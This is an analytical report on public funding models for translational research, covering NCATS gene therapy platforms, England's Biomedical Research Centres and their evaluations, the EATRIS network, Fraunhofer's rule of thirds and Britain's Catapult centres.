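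After more than a decade of work, the centres are still seeking that recognition. Companies don't need it to use a chip in their own early decisions, so it is not the only measure of success. Researchers have also used chips to study kidney disease and the effects of space travel. But the original idea needs a more direct test. Researchers could give a laboratory a set of coded compounds, including some that passed animal tests and later harmed people, and see how many of the harmful ones it can identify using the chips. The set would also have to include safe drugs, because a chip that wrongly flagged many of them would be of little use.

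Most gene therapies use a virus to carry a gene into cells, and developers can use the same virus for different diseases. NCATS reports that its platform programme is developing four therapies this way, two with one type of virus and two with another. The programme publishes its regulatory documents so that other developers can copy them.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose each therapy costs $10 million to prepare for trials, including $6 million for work that all four could share. Preparing them separately would cost $40 million, and sharing the common work would reduce the total to $22 million. The actual saving depends on how much of the earlier evidence the FDA will accept for a new therapy, and on whether the shared virus suits each disease.

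In 2025 doctors treated a baby known as KJ with a gene-editing therapy designed to correct his particular mutation in his liver cells. KJ had CPS1 deficiency, which lets ammonia rise to levels that can damage the brain or kill. A research team supported by NCATS and other parts of the NIH developed the therapy, and KJ received it six months after his diagnosis, according to NCATS's budget request. The work was part of a gene-editing programme funded by the NIH's Common Fund, so NCATS shares the credit.

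Brooks told the council that the therapy had benefited KJ and that it was part of a wider effort to build a reusable platform. Researchers could keep the delivery method and much of the editing system, and change only the part that directs the editor to a particular mutation. KJ's case shows that they can make such a treatment quickly for one child, but not yet that the next will be cheaper or faster. They could check this by recording the time, cost and new safety tests that each later patient's treatment requires.

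A therapy made for one child has almost no market, so a company would have to earn its money by using the platform for many patients. Brooks said NCATS was still exploring how that might work.

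## Biomedical Research Centres in England and the EATRIS network in Europe

England funds 20 Biomedical Research Centres, each a partnership between a hospital and a university, with an average of about £8 million a year per centre. EATRIS, by contrast, is a European network that links some 170 research institutes in 15 countries. Its central office has less than half the funding of an average English centre to cover the whole network.

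### How a hospital wins a centre

The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), which funds research for the health department, set up the first Biomedical Research Centres in 2007. The University of Oxford describes its centre as one of the original five. The money goes to an NHS trust, a public body that runs one or more hospitals, and the trust's main partner is a university. Many of the researchers are doctors who work for both and can try a new treatment on their own patients, so a centre's first users are often close to its laboratories. Other hospitals will still want larger trials before adopting the treatment.

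Trusts compete for centres about every five years. In the current round, a panel of international experts and members of the public judged the bids, according to Pathology in Practice. The 20 winners were to share £790 million from December 2022 to November 2027. *The Added Value of NIHR Biomedical Research Centres* (Mahon, Littlewood and Hex, 2026) gives a later end date of March 2028 and a total of about £840 million.

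The awards vary widely. Bristol won nearly £12 million, Cambridge £86.2 million, and University College London Hospitals £90.2 million. The Shelford Group, an association of large teaching hospitals, reports that eight of its members won almost £484 million between them, about 61% of the original total.

Each bid combines several themes, or research programmes in fields such as cancer or vaccines, so researchers first have to compete inside their own university and trust. Researchers in Oxford had until 22 May 2026 to propose themes for the next round. A steering committee then used the proposals to decide the new centre's structure. Oxford BRC (2026) told applicants it expected theme leaders to be full professors by April 2028, with a record of early research in patients and of turning discoveries into benefits for them. Nobody may lead a theme for more than two full terms or ten years,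 whichever is longer.

### What the money buys

A centre's award is core funding, meaning public money given to an institute rather than to a particular project. The centre can move money between projects within its themes without applying for a new grant. The NIHR intends the funding for early studies in people, before the large trials that decide whether a treatment works. Unlike a CTSA hub's pilot grants, the funding can be used to advance one particular treatment.

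In 2023/24, the centres paid their staff £116 million, equal to 61% of what they received from the NIHR and the health department. They employed 4,342 people, who did the work of 1,825 full-time staff, so the average person spent about two days a week on centre work.

When the NIHR announced the current round, its chief executive, Lucy Chappell, credited the centres with results including gene therapies for haemophilia and motor neurone disease, the first treatment for Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (CJD), a nose-drop vaccine for whooping cough and a national study of the long-term effects of Covid (Cambridge BRC, 2022).

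CJD is a fatal disease in which a misfolded protein spreads through the brain. Scientists at University College London made an antibody that attaches to the normal form of the protein, to try to stop it from misfolding too. Doctors at the partner hospital gave the antibody to six patients in 2018 and 2019, with funding from the centre and several other sources. The patients tolerated it well, but all of them continued to decline and died, so a "treatment" on Chappell's list can mean a first attempt that didn't save anyone. The partnership still did its job of taking an idea from the laboratory to patients, for a disease so rare that few companies would work on it.

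The next round will run from 2028 to 2033. The NIHR has offered £600 million for it, up to £50 million per centre, and bids closed on 17 September 2026. pharmaphorum's *£600m funding call opens for UK biomedical research centres* presents this as an expansion of the network, while HSJ's *‘Vital’ NHS research centres face funding cut* reports a cut of up to £187 million. Annual funding would fall from about £158 million to £120 million, or by 24%. The NIHR has set aside another £260 million for partnerships in which the centres, companies and other organizations work on shared problems. Total funding could therefore stay level, but a trust would have to work with others to get a share of the £260 million.

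### Evaluations of the centres

The earliest evaluations collected opinions. For *Changing the Translational Research Landscape* (Marjanovic, Soper and colleagues, 2012), the research organization RAND Europe asked senior executives what they thought smaller bodies called Biomedical Research Units had achieved. Executives know whether a scheme has changed how their hospital and university work together, but their institutions also benefit from the money.

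Oxford's centre commissioned a broader evaluation of itself from RAND Europe and the Office of Health Economics. *'Macro' Evaluation of the NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre* (Lichten, Pollitt and colleagues, 2017) used three studies to examine the centre's effects on health, the economy and science since 2007, treating the centre as a whole instead of adding up its projects. Oxford was a leading medical university long before it had a centre, so it is hard to show what the centre added by studying Oxford alone. Citation counts have the same weakness as they did for the American hubs.

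Smith, Channon and colleagues (2019), in *A macroeconomic assessment of the impact of medical research expenditure*, argued that the usual ways of calculating a return don't suit early research, because most of its health benefits arrive after the study has ended. They estimated the effects on the wider economy instead. A 2020 University of York evaluation also counted this kind of knock-on spending, but the Treasury now tells departments not to use such spending to justify a programme.

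Mahon and colleagues updated the York evaluation for the health department in April 2026. They used a model to estimate that every extra £100 the NIHR spends on the centres brings benefits worth £247.82 over 20 years.

The first step in the model is to estimate how much private investment public funding brings in. In national data, a 1% rise in government spending on biomedical research is associated with a 0.68% rise in private spending. Private spending was £5.01 billion in 2022 and public spending was £3.23 billion, so an extra £1 of public money is associated with 0.68 × 5.01 ÷ 3.23, or £1.05, of private money. In the model, £100 from the NIHR therefore brings in £105 from companies.

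The model also includes health benefits. Earlier studies of four disease areas, with updated values, suggest that research eventually produces health gains worth 13% of its cost every year. These studies measure health in quality-adjusted life years. One quality-adjusted life year is a year of life in full health, and its current official value is £70,000. The model delays the benefits by ten years and discounts them by 1.5% a year.

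Companies also make a profit. Mahon and colleagues count only 3% a year of it, because they assume that companies earn 10% a year on their research but could have earned 7% elsewhere. They exclude the 37.1% that belongs to foreign-owned companies and discount the rest by 3.5% a year.

These inputs reproduce the published total to the penny if the benefits run from year 10 to year 20 and the 13% applies to the companies' £105 as well as to the NIHR's £100. The table shows the resulting breakdown, which is not in the York report. (Mahon and colleagues put the share from health at around 92%, slightly lower than the 95% here.)

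| Source of benefit | Value per £100 of NIHR money |
|---|---|
| Health gains from the NIHR's £100 | £115 |
| Health gains from the companies' £105 | £120 |
| Profits of UK-owned companies | £13 |
| Total | £248 |

More than half of the return therefore comes from company research that is attributed to the NIHR in the model. If companies would have done that research anyway, £100 of public money brings back only £115, and the net gain falls from £148 to £15. Mahon and colleagues took their estimate of the link between public and private spending from the 2020 evaluation, which warned that the data were poor and that the result depended on the details of the statistical model.

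The evaluation has no comparison group, and its estimates of health gains and private investment come from medical research in general. The model would produce the same result if the NIHR spent the £100 on ordinary grants. The evaluation therefore supports funding medical research, but it can't show whether giving the money to 20 hospitals is a good way to do so.

The result is also sensitive to method. The 2020 evaluation put the annual return at 29%. The new one gives 4.7%, or 10.0% with spillovers, which are benefits to organizations that learn from research they didn't pay for. Most of the fall comes from changes such as discounting future benefits and using a lower spillover rate for public research. Mahon and colleagues searched for new measurements of spillovers and found none, so they advise showing the returns with and without spillovers side by side. The summary's cash figures per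 £1 are harder to compare, because the £2.47 without spillovers includes the original pound and the £5.78 with spillovers excludes it.

The evaluation also reports that the centres attracted £6.03 from other sources for every £1 from the NIHR. This seems too high, because the figure labelled as other funding equals the centres' total income. Subtracting the NIHR's money gives £5.03. Mahon and colleagues caution that such ratios don't separate money that a centre attracted from money it would have received anyway.

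### EATRIS as a legal body

EATRIS began as a planning project with €4.2 million from the European Commission for 2008 to 2010. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 7 November 2013* made it a European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC), a legal form for research facilities that several countries run together. An ERIC can sign contracts and employ staff in its own name, and it is exempt from value-added tax on many purchases. If it fails, each country is liable for the debts only up to its own annual contribution.

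The members of EATRIS are governments, each with one vote on the board that sets its budget. Each government must create a national centre and make its institutes' facilities available to EATRIS. The institutes keep their own staff, equipment and budgets, and a small office in Amsterdam coordinates them.

For the first five years, each country paid a fee of at least €50,000 a year, and no founder that committed for the full period paid more than €140,000. A country that joined late paid 25% extra but got this back if it stayed five years. The Netherlands, as host, added €500,000 a year until 2015 and €50,000 a year afterwards.

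Member countries' fees now cover less than half of EATRIS's budget. Its *Annual Report 2025* shows income of €4.1 million, of which €1.9 million came from member countries and €2.2 million from grants. Split evenly among its 171 institutes, that would give each about €24,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for one scientist. Institutes join for contacts, a place in European grant applications and perhaps some paying customers.

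EATRIS groups the institutes into five technology platforms, covering gene and cell therapies, biomarkers (measurable signs of disease), imaging, small-molecule drugs and vaccines. The platforms help EATRIS find the right laboratory for a request and also develop joint projects. The gene and cell therapy platform has 56 institutes and is mapping which European centres can manufacture such treatments and test them in patients.

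### Finding a laboratory for a company

Suppose a small company wants to see where its new drug goes in the body. It needs a laboratory that can attach a radioactive label to the drug and track it with a scanner. EATRIS's *Fostering Industry* describes how the network's matchmaking service would handle the request.

The company signs a letter that covers confidentiality and terms. EATRIS then sends its institutes a non-confidential version of the research proposal and asks which of them are interested and have capacity. Two weeks later the company gets a report and chooses which groups to talk to. EATRIS can help negotiate the contract, using its own templates, and charges nothing if there is no match.

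This could save a company with no academic contacts a lot of time. But few companies use the service, and the office's figures show that its work has moved towards giving advice.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research services | 28 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| Value of research services to institutes | €8.2 million | €341,000 | €172,000 | €177,000 |
| Assessments and expert advice | 29 | 29 | 10 | 22 |
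| Mentoring | 15 | 84 | 57 | 90 |
| Service fees earned by the office | €53,000 | €115,000 | €142,000 | €197,000 |

One or two large contracts may explain the high value in 2022, but the number of research services also fell by more than half. Fees have grown every year but still make up only about 5% of the office's income. EU programmes pay for much of the mentoring, so its growth may be due more to the supply of EU money than to researchers' willingness to pay for it.

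Charities are probably the more promising customers. A patients' charity may receive a proposal from a good academic scientist who has never manufactured a drug or dealt with a regulator. EATRIS sells an assessment of whether the proposed therapy is feasible, which draws on scientific, manufacturing, regulatory and market expertise. In 2025 it supported 11 proposals to a scheme run by the Spanish cancer charity AECC, and the two then agreed to keep working together in 2026.

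### An academic project in EATRIS

EATRIS coordinates REMEDi4ALL, an EU project that helps researchers find new uses for existing drugs. Its many partners share a budget of €22.6 million for the five years to August 2027. The project started with four drug projects, including one on brittle bone disease, an inherited condition.

Repurposing an existing drug still takes a lot of work. Regulators will want new studies if a drug approved for adults is to be given to children, or if a cream has to become a tablet. Health systems must also decide whether the benefit is worth the price. REMEDi4ALL helps its projects with the science, regulation, funding and business planning. For the brittle bone project, patients helped work out how an assessor should value the drug's benefits. REMEDi4ALL reported on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, that one trial was due to start within months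 and that another, in pancreatic cancer, was already enrolling patients.

These are steps towards use, but REMEDi4ALL selected the four projects before it began, and it may have chosen ones nearly ready for a trial. Later applicants would be a better test of its help. More than 250 people have contacted its advice service, about 60 of them patients, their relatives or their representatives. One father's enquiry led to a project on DDX3X syndrome, a rare genetic disorder that affects development. As with the American hubs' services, an evaluator could compare the projects that got detailed help with similar ones the service had no room for.

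There is little evidence on EATRIS as a whole. Its annual report lists 148 publications, 1,697 trainees and 212 users, including 31 companies, but doesn't estimate what would have happened without EATRIS. The only outside opinion in the report comes from the scientific advisory board, whose members the national directors select. The board praised the year's progress and asked for better measures of patient benefit, regulatory progress and economic value.

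EATRIS also has to keep 15 governments satisfied. Its *Annual Report 2021* says it depends on its members' willingness to promote and take part in its activities. Since 2024 it has given countries six-month turns to showcase their research at events and online. These showcases make sense for an organization that depends on subscriptions, although they don't obviously bring any treatment closer to patients.

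### Hospitals and countries that drop out

An English trust can lose its centre. Guy's and St Thomas', a large London trust, had one in the previous round but is not among the 20 current centres listed by National Health Executive. An evaluator could compare its research before and after the loss with research at similar trusts that kept their centres. No such study appears to have been published.

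The table uses figures from the York evaluation to show what centres in each region received in the last year before the pandemic and in 2023/24, after the current round had begun. Other income is the total minus the money from the NIHR and the health department.

| Region | NIHR and health department money | Other income |
|---|---|---|
| London | £76 million → £46 million | £706 million → £389 million |
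| South Central (Oxford, Southampton) | £35 million → £61 million | £225 million → £230 million |
| East of England (Cambridge) | £8 million → £11 million | £78 million → £74 million |
| West Midlands | £2 million → £14 million | £13 million → £58 million |

London and the West Midlands fit the theory that other funders follow the NIHR, but South Central doesn't. Its NIHR money rose by £26 million, which should have brought in another £132 million at the national ratio of £5.03 of other income for every £1 from the NIHR. Its other income rose by only £5 million.

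Even London's fall may partly reflect how income is counted. When a trust loses its centre, its researchers may keep their grants from charities and companies, but these no longer count as a centre's income. A proper study would have to follow the researchers and their trials wherever they went.

It would also have to account for why a trust lost its award, since the trust may have been declining already and its research might have shrunk even with a new one. The £50 million limit in the next round avoids much of this problem. University College London Hospitals, Oxford and Cambridge each won more than £86 million last time, so their awards will fall by over 40% even if their bids are excellent. If the number of early trials at these centres then drops compared with centres below the limit, the cut is a likely cause. Only a few centres are above the limit, so a small effect would be hard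 to detect. The NIHR would also need to start collecting comparable figures before the money changes in 2028.

EATRIS holds no competition that an institute could lose, but countries can leave after five years if they give a year's notice. Denmark and Estonia were founding members, and neither is on the 2025 member list. In principle, an evaluator could check whether Danish institutes joined fewer European projects after Denmark left. But a founder's fee was at most €140,000 a year, far too little for its effect to be detectable in a whole country's research.

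## Fraunhofer institutes and research paid for partly by its users

Companies paid the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, Germany's largest organization for applied research, €966 million in 2025 for contract work and licences to its inventions. That was nearly a third of its budget for contract research, a far larger share than EATRIS's office earns from fees. Britain's Catapult centres and America's Manufacturing USA were both partly modelled on Fraunhofer.

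Fraunhofer had 30,898 staff and 75 institutes at the end of 2025, and a total budget of €3.6 billion, according to its annual report for that year, *Innovations for People and Markets*. Each institute specializes in a technology or an industry, such as lasers, polymers or batteries. Companies pay an institute's engineers to work on their technical problems. The OECD notes that each institute finds its own customers and manages its own budget. But the institutes are not separate legal bodies, so headquarters can step in when one gets into trouble.

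### The rule of thirds

Core funding from Germany's federal and state governments may make up no more than a third of Fraunhofer's income for contract research. The federal government pays 90% of this core funding. The institutes have to earn the rest of their income, and each is supposed to get about half of it from companies and half from public projects won in competition.

The actual shares are close to this. The last row of the table is what remains after subtracting the published shares, so it may include some money from Fraunhofer's reserves.

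| Source of money for contract research | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 28.8% | 31.0% |
| German federal and state projects | 32.8% | 30.1% |
| EU projects | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Other projects | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Core funding | 28.7% | 28.9% |

Core funding pays for research that no company has ordered yet. In its early decades Fraunhofer had little money for research of its own, so it had little to offer clients and earned little from contracts. Military research helped it overcome this problem.

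The rule covers only contract research, which is 88% of Fraunhofer's budget. The rest goes on new buildings and on long-term programmes such as defence research and a centre in Münster for testing ways to manufacture batteries. The federal government is giving the battery centre up to €500 million, and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia about €320 million. The centre produced its first working battery cell in December 2025, using only European machinery. Governments commit money to projects of this size before they know whether manufacturers want the results.

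### When an institute loses a client

People often describe Fraunhofer's core funding as a reward for winning contracts, and the one-third limit can have that effect. Suppose an institute gets €10 million a year each from core funding, companies and public projects, and a car maker cancels a contract worth €3 million a year. The institute's outside income falls from €20 million to €17 million. If core funding is limited to a third of total income, it can't exceed half of outside income, so it must fall to €8.5 million, bringing the institute's total loss to €4.5 million a year. Winning a new €3 million contract would have raised the limit on core funding to €11.5 million.

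In practice, the link between contract income and core funding is looser. The limit applies to Fraunhofer as a whole, and headquarters divides the money among the institutes. Winning more contracts doesn't by itself increase the total, because the governments have agreed on regular increases for the big research organizations under a pact that runs until 2030. Extra core funding for one institute therefore leaves less for the others.

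Fraunhofer IAP's *The Institute in figures* reports that the polymer research institute in Potsdam received €7.5 million from companies in 2024, up 2.7% from 2023, and €12.7 million from public projects, up 28.3%. Its internal funding from Fraunhofer, essentially core funding, fell by 10.9% to €9.8 million. These figures imply that internal funding made up about 39% of the institute's income in 2023 and 33% in 2024. Headquarters had evidently let that share exceed a third, and when outside income grew, it replaced some of the internal funding instead of attracting more.

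Since 2025 Fraunhofer has also scored its institutes on whether they can survive under the funding model. The score covers an institute's current finances, the balance between its sources of income, and its capacity for new ideas. Headquarters can intervene when an institute is in serious difficulty, so an institute that loses clients can lose some of its independence as well as money.

### What a customer's payment proves

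A company that pays for research has decided that the result is worth at least the price. The American hubs and the English centres face this test much less, because the committees and panels that choose what to fund don't have to use the results. The test is also quicker, since an institute will learn within a year or two if nobody wants its work, while NCATS may wait a decade to learn whether a drug candidate was a good choice.

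But the test covers less of Fraunhofer's work than the €966 million total suggests. Of that total, €198 million was licence fees, which mostly come from research done years earlier. Companies paid the other €768 million for contract work, about a quarter of the contract research budget.

A company's payment doesn't show that the work would not have been done without the institute either, since the company might otherwise have hired an engineering firm or used its own staff. An institute funded entirely by contracts would also neglect results that its clients' rivals could copy, which are the results that most need public money.

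Depending on clients also gives an institute a reason to shift towards short jobs for companies it already knows. A director with a gap in this year's budget can offer to improve an old client's machine that the institute helped to design, while a new technology may need five years of work before anyone will pay for it.

In June 2026 Fraunhofer's president, Holger Hanselka, said that Fraunhofer relies mainly on contract research, and less on founding companies, because clients need solutions that "work immediately", according to Fraunhofer's *Transferring Technology to Industry* (2026). The remark shows that the pressure comes from clients, but not that the institutes have given in to it. Fraunhofer's own project records should make it possible to check, by tracking the length of contracts and the share of income from new clients at each institute.

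### Do companies gain from hiring Fraunhofer?

Comin, Licht and colleagues have already used those records to study Fraunhofer's clients. *Do Companies Benefit from Public Research Organizations?* (2019) matches the records with the German part of the Community Innovation Survey, which tracks the performance of a large group of firms over time. The contracts date from 1997 to 2014, according to the economists' VoxEU summary of an earlier version of the paper.

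Companies that hire Fraunhofer may be better managed than others and would then grow faster anyway. The usual remedy is to find something that affects a company's spending on Fraunhofer but has no other effect on its growth, such as a subsidy given out by lottery. Comin and colleagues instead used a method that the economist Arthur Lewbel published in 2012, which relies on spending varying more among some kinds of firm than among others.

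An invented example shows the idea. Among small firms, spending on Fraunhofer has a variance of 1 and a covariance with growth of 3. (Covariance measures how far two quantities move together.) Among large firms, the variance is 4 and the covariance is 6. Each covariance has two parts, one from the true effect of spending and one from good management, which raises both spending and growth:

- Small firms: 3 = (effect × 1) + management
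- Large firms: 6 = (effect × 4) + management

If the management part is the same in both groups, subtracting the first line from the second gives 3 = effect × 3, so the true effect is 1. Looking only at small firms and ignoring management would have given an effect of 3. The method gives the wrong answer if good management links spending and growth more strongly in large firms than in small ones, which is hard to check because nobody observes good management directly.

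Comin and colleagues estimate that a 1% increase in the size of a firm's Fraunhofer contracts raises its sales growth by 1.3 percentage points and its productivity growth by 0.8 points in the short run. Over 15 years, the effects add up to 18% on sales and 12% on productivity. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated similar short-run effects of 1.4 and 0.7 points, and also found that clients hired more graduates and earned a larger share of their sales from new products.

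The gains were larger for firms that worked with Fraunhofer more often, and larger for projects that created new technology than for those that only applied existing technology. So returning clients are not a bad sign in themselves, but an institute that shifts towards routine work is probably doing less valuable work.

The short-run effect on sales, 1.3 percentage points of extra growth from a 1% increase in spending on Fraunhofer contracts, is too large to believe if taken literally. For a firm with sales of €50 million that pays Fraunhofer €100,000, it would mean that an extra €1,000 in contracts brings an extra €650,000 in sales. The earlier version also contains a separate estimate that each extra euro of contracts brings €13.18 in sales, or about €13,000 for €1,000. The two estimates are much closer if the 1.3 points come from doubling the contract, since the extra €100,000 would then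 bring €650,000 by the first estimate and €1.3 million by the second. The published effect therefore probably corresponds to a much larger increase in spending than 1%, although Fraunhofer repeats the 1% figure on its website.

The estimates for the whole economy also differ widely. The earlier version calculates that the €0.68 billion companies were spending on Fraunhofer raised value added in Germany by €2.2 billion a year, slightly more than Fraunhofer's budget at the time. The 2019 version says that doubling the €0.68 billion would raise productivity across the economy by 0.55%. In an economy of roughly €3 trillion, that is more than €16 billion, or seven to eight times the earlier estimate.

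The estimates for individual firms leave out losses to others. If a client sells more because a German competitor sells less, Germany gains less than the client does. The estimates also leave out several possible benefits, including benefits from spin-off companies and public projects, and benefits to foreign clients, whose contracts brought in €217 million in 2025. The study doesn't test the effect of the funding rule, because it doesn't compare Fraunhofer with institutes that governments fund differently.

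Comin and colleagues were not entirely independent of Fraunhofer. Comin, Licht and colleagues (2018) lists one of them, Torben Schubert, as working at a Fraunhofer institute. That doesn't invalidate the results, but it is a reason for other economists to repeat the analysis with the same confidential records. The other evidence Fraunhofer cites is weaker. In a survey of 215 small and medium-sized clients, more than 80% said they would work with it again, which shows that they were satisfied but not how much they gained.

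### MP3

MP3, Fraunhofer's best-known success, was very unlike a short job for an existing client. The format makes music files smaller by discarding detail that listeners are unlikely to notice. It came from the Fraunhofer institute in Erlangen, where researchers began working on music compression in the 1980s. It took them about a decade to reach the ".mp3" file extension, which Fraunhofer dates to 1995, and several more years passed before portable players made the format a mass product.

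Fraunhofer earned licence fees from companies that used its MP3 patents, but much of the money from selling players and music went to foreign companies such as Apple. The MP3 patents have expired. Fraunhofer still owns patents on other audio and video formats, and it licenses them through pools in which several owners offer their patents together. It spends the income from these pools on early research that no client has ordered.

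Other groups were developing ways to compress music, so listeners would probably have got something similar without Fraunhofer. Germany benefited because one of its own institutes held some of the patents. MP3 is also a poor guide to what an ordinary project achieves. Fraunhofer holds patents on about 7,000 inventions, and few of them can have earned as much.

### Unspent money and a strained budget

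Germany's federal auditors have criticized the way research organizations hold on to unused public money. The Bundesrechnungshof's *Information über die Entwicklung des Einzelplans 30* (2025), a report to parliament on the research ministry's budget, explains that some of the organizations' funding counts as spent as soon as they receive it, even if much of it is still unused at the end of the year. The ministry's draft budget for 2026 was €1.1 billion smaller than the previous year's, and the ministry still had to find €431 million of savings within it. The auditors wrote that other programmes have to absorb most of these savings because the ministry doesn't touch the money that research organizations have carried over.

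The ministry rejected most of the report's criticisms. Letting Fraunhofer carry money over makes practical sense, because research doesn't follow the calendar year and Fraunhofer can't legally borrow from banks. But the sums are large. At the end of 2025 Fraunhofer was entitled to €357 million in carried-over money from the research ministry, roughly two-fifths of a year's core funding for contract research. The governments had approved some of it only that year.

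Fraunhofer's income from companies rose every year from €723 million in 2021 to €966 million in 2025, without adjusting for inflation, despite a weak economy. The 11% increase in 2025 slightly overstates the trend, because roughly a third of it came from licence fees and part of that third was an accounting effect, but contract income alone still grew by 9%.

Public projects have been the weaker source of income. Federal project money fell by 11% in 2025, and Fraunhofer took €60 million from its reserve of past licence fees to balance the budget and help institutes that needed more money. After this and other withdrawals, the reserve stood at €231 million, down €97 million in a year. At that rate it would last a little over two years. Fraunhofer also had 979 fewer staff at the end of 2025 than a year earlier.

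Fraunhofer expects its income from companies to grow noticeably more slowly in 2026 than in recent years. Hanselka said in June that German industry's problems were also affecting the funding model, and that Fraunhofer had begun a reorganization in response. A long recession would test the model more than the past few years have, because companies could cut their contracts just as the government was cutting its projects.

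Customers also can't supervise the organization as a whole. A company that orders a sensor can judge the sensor but has no reason to check how the board behaves. In 2025 Fraunhofer's senate, its supervisory body, was still examining the conduct of former executive board members, and Fraunhofer was cooperating with public prosecutors in Munich.

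## Catapult centres and Manufacturing USA

Around 2010, Britain and the United States both began building something like Fraunhofer. Britain's Catapult centres and America's Manufacturing USA institutes help companies and researchers turn new technology into products, and both started with public money. A Catapult was meant to keep getting about a third of its income from a government grant, renewable every five years, while an American institute was meant to stop needing core funding after five to seven years.

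### Technology readiness levels

Both programmes describe a technology's progress in technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that NASA developed. For a 3-D-printed plastic aircraft part, level 3 means that a laboratory has printed small samples and shown that the plastic is strong enough to be worth pursuing. At level 5, engineers have printed a trial part and tested it under heat and vibration like those on an aircraft. At level 8, the finished part has passed its qualification tests and is ready to install. At level 9, it has worked in normal service.

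Manufacturing USA's institutes work mainly on levels 4 to 7. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Advanced Manufacturing* (2019) that National Science Foundation officials gave this as one reason for not sponsoring an institute, since their agency funds levels 1 to 3.

The scale measures how mature a technology is but not whether anyone wants it. The printed part could reach level 8 and still cost three times as much as a metal one. The institutes also disagree about the level at which to hand a technology over to companies. The National Academies' *A Vision for the Manufacturing USA Program in 2030 and 2035* (2026) recommends that each institute record the level at which it takes on a technology and the level it aims for.

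### Hauser's centres

The Catapults began with a 2010 report by the technology entrepreneur Hermann Hauser to the business secretary, Lord Mandelson. *The Current and Future Role of Technology and Innovation Centres in the UK* recommended a national network of centres. The government opened seven between October 2011 and August 2013. The first, High Value Manufacturing, was a group of seven centres. The other six covered cell and gene therapy, satellites, offshore renewable energy, digital technology, cities and transport.

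A new Catapult normally received a core grant of £10 million a year for five years. Under the "thirds" model, borrowed from Fraunhofer, it was meant to earn about the same amount from companies and win a similar amount in competitions for joint research by companies and universities. Government agencies pay for much of that research, so a Catapult could meet the target and still get more than half its income from public funds.

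Like Fraunhofer's institutes, the Catapults have their own equipment and engineers, as the National Academies' *Catapult* explains. They are private non-profit companies, which lets them pay commercial salaries and reassures clients who share secrets with them. But this status limited the government's control, because Innovate UK, the agency that pays the core grants, could send only an observer to a Catapult's board.

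### The review of 2017

When the first seven Catapults were due for renewal, the business department hired Ernst & Young to review them. Ernst & Young's *Catapult Network Review* (2017) concluded that the idea was sound but most of the centres had carried it out poorly. Only High Value Manufacturing had met the thirds model. The table shows how far some of the others fell short over the four financial years to 2017. The amounts are calculated from the shortfalls Ernst & Young published.

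| Income | Original target | Revised target | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| From companies (Digital, Future Cities and Transport Systems) | £23 million | £15 million | £8 million |
| From collaborative research (those three, Offshore Renewable Energy, and Cell and Gene Therapy) | £39 million | £18 million | £14 million |

Even the original targets were far below what the thirds model required. At £10 million a year each, Digital, Future Cities and Transport Systems would have received more than £100 million in core grants over this period. Under the model, they should have earned as much from companies, but they earned £8 million.

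Innovate UK had been slow to step in. Its figures for the core grants it had paid differed materially from the Catapults' figures for what they had received, and nobody had compared the two until the review. Innovate UK had also given the centres too many targets, most of them for activity rather than results.

Two consultancies tried to estimate the Catapults' economic impact, but the data were too poor for a firm answer. Ernst & Young judged it "more likely than not" that the extra impact so far had been insignificant, partly because the network was badly run. The oldest centre was only six years old at the time. They were more confident about High Value Manufacturing and Cell and Gene Therapy, largely because of case studies the two centres supplied.

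Ernst & Young advised the government to open no more Catapults until it had fixed these problems, and said Digital, Future Cities and Transport Systems should agree a 12-month plan or risk losing their funding. Future Cities and Transport Systems merged in 2019, and Digital stayed open. Hauser had called in 2014 for 30 centres by 2030 (UK government, *Hauser report calls for long-term expansion of Catapult network*, 2014), but there were nine by May 2022 (Medicines Discovery Catapult, *House of Lords Recognises Catapult Network as a Critical National Asset*).

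### Why High Value Manufacturing did better

High Value Manufacturing had a head start because the government built it partly from existing centres, including one in Sheffield that had worked with Boeing since 2001. It began with equipment, experienced engineers and paying clients. By 2014 it was getting 40% of its funding from industry, the news service Science|Business reported in *Review praises UK's seven Catapults and calls for a total of 30*. Hauser thought five of the other centres were then too young to judge.

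It also had customers with research budgets who could estimate what the research was worth to them. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, can work out how much it would save by cutting titanium faster. Future Cities had to look for customers among local councils, which rarely have money for research and may not agree on what a better city would look like.

Management made a difference too. Ernst & Young credited High Value Manufacturing with planning its work around economic benefits and looking for new sources of research money. The Catapult helped create the Faraday Challenge, a government programme for battery research. Across the network, Catapults did better when their chairs had relevant business experience.

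But High Value Manufacturing relied more on government money than its result suggests. When Ernst & Young tested the thirds model, they counted only the core grant as public money. About a quarter of the network's funding came from other government sources, and most of that went to High Value Manufacturing. Its success shows that a government can expand centres that companies already pay for, but it is weaker evidence that a government can create one from nothing.

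### A shared factory for cell therapies

The Cell and Gene Therapy Catapult, which did start from nothing, built a manufacturing centre in Stevenage, north of London, where companies can rent clean rooms that meet medical standards. A company needs these rooms before it can run a trial of a new cell therapy, and building its own is a large expense when it doesn't yet know whether the therapy works.

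Autolus, a spin-off from University College London, used a Catapult-run building in Stevenage to make a leukaemia treatment from patients' own immune cells for its main trial. Autolus staff did the manufacturing, while the Catapult ran the building and shared services. Autolus then built its own factory in the same town, and the FDA approved the treatment in November 2024.

Autolus brought the problem, did most of the work and used the result. The Catapult saved it from building a factory too early. Without the Catapult, Autolus might have hired a contract manufacturer, probably at a higher price or with a longer wait, so the Catapult can't take full credit for the treatment.

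### Parliament's more favourable view

The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee judged the Catapults more favourably in February 2021. It found that they made a valuable contribution and that the government was unlikely to meet its research spending targets without giving them more support, according to UK Parliament's *Government should do more for innovation and research sector* (2021). The committee also asked for longer-term funding.

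The committee blamed some of the Catapults' difficulties on the government's rules. PublicTechnology's *Report recommends changes to funding rules to help innovation centres collaborate* explains that these rules made it hard for Catapults to work with universities and often left companies with too much of the risk in ambitious projects. Ernst & Young had already noted that funding for collaborative research had shrunk. A Catapult could therefore miss the thirds target partly because the government had made collaborative funding, one of the three thirds, harder to win.

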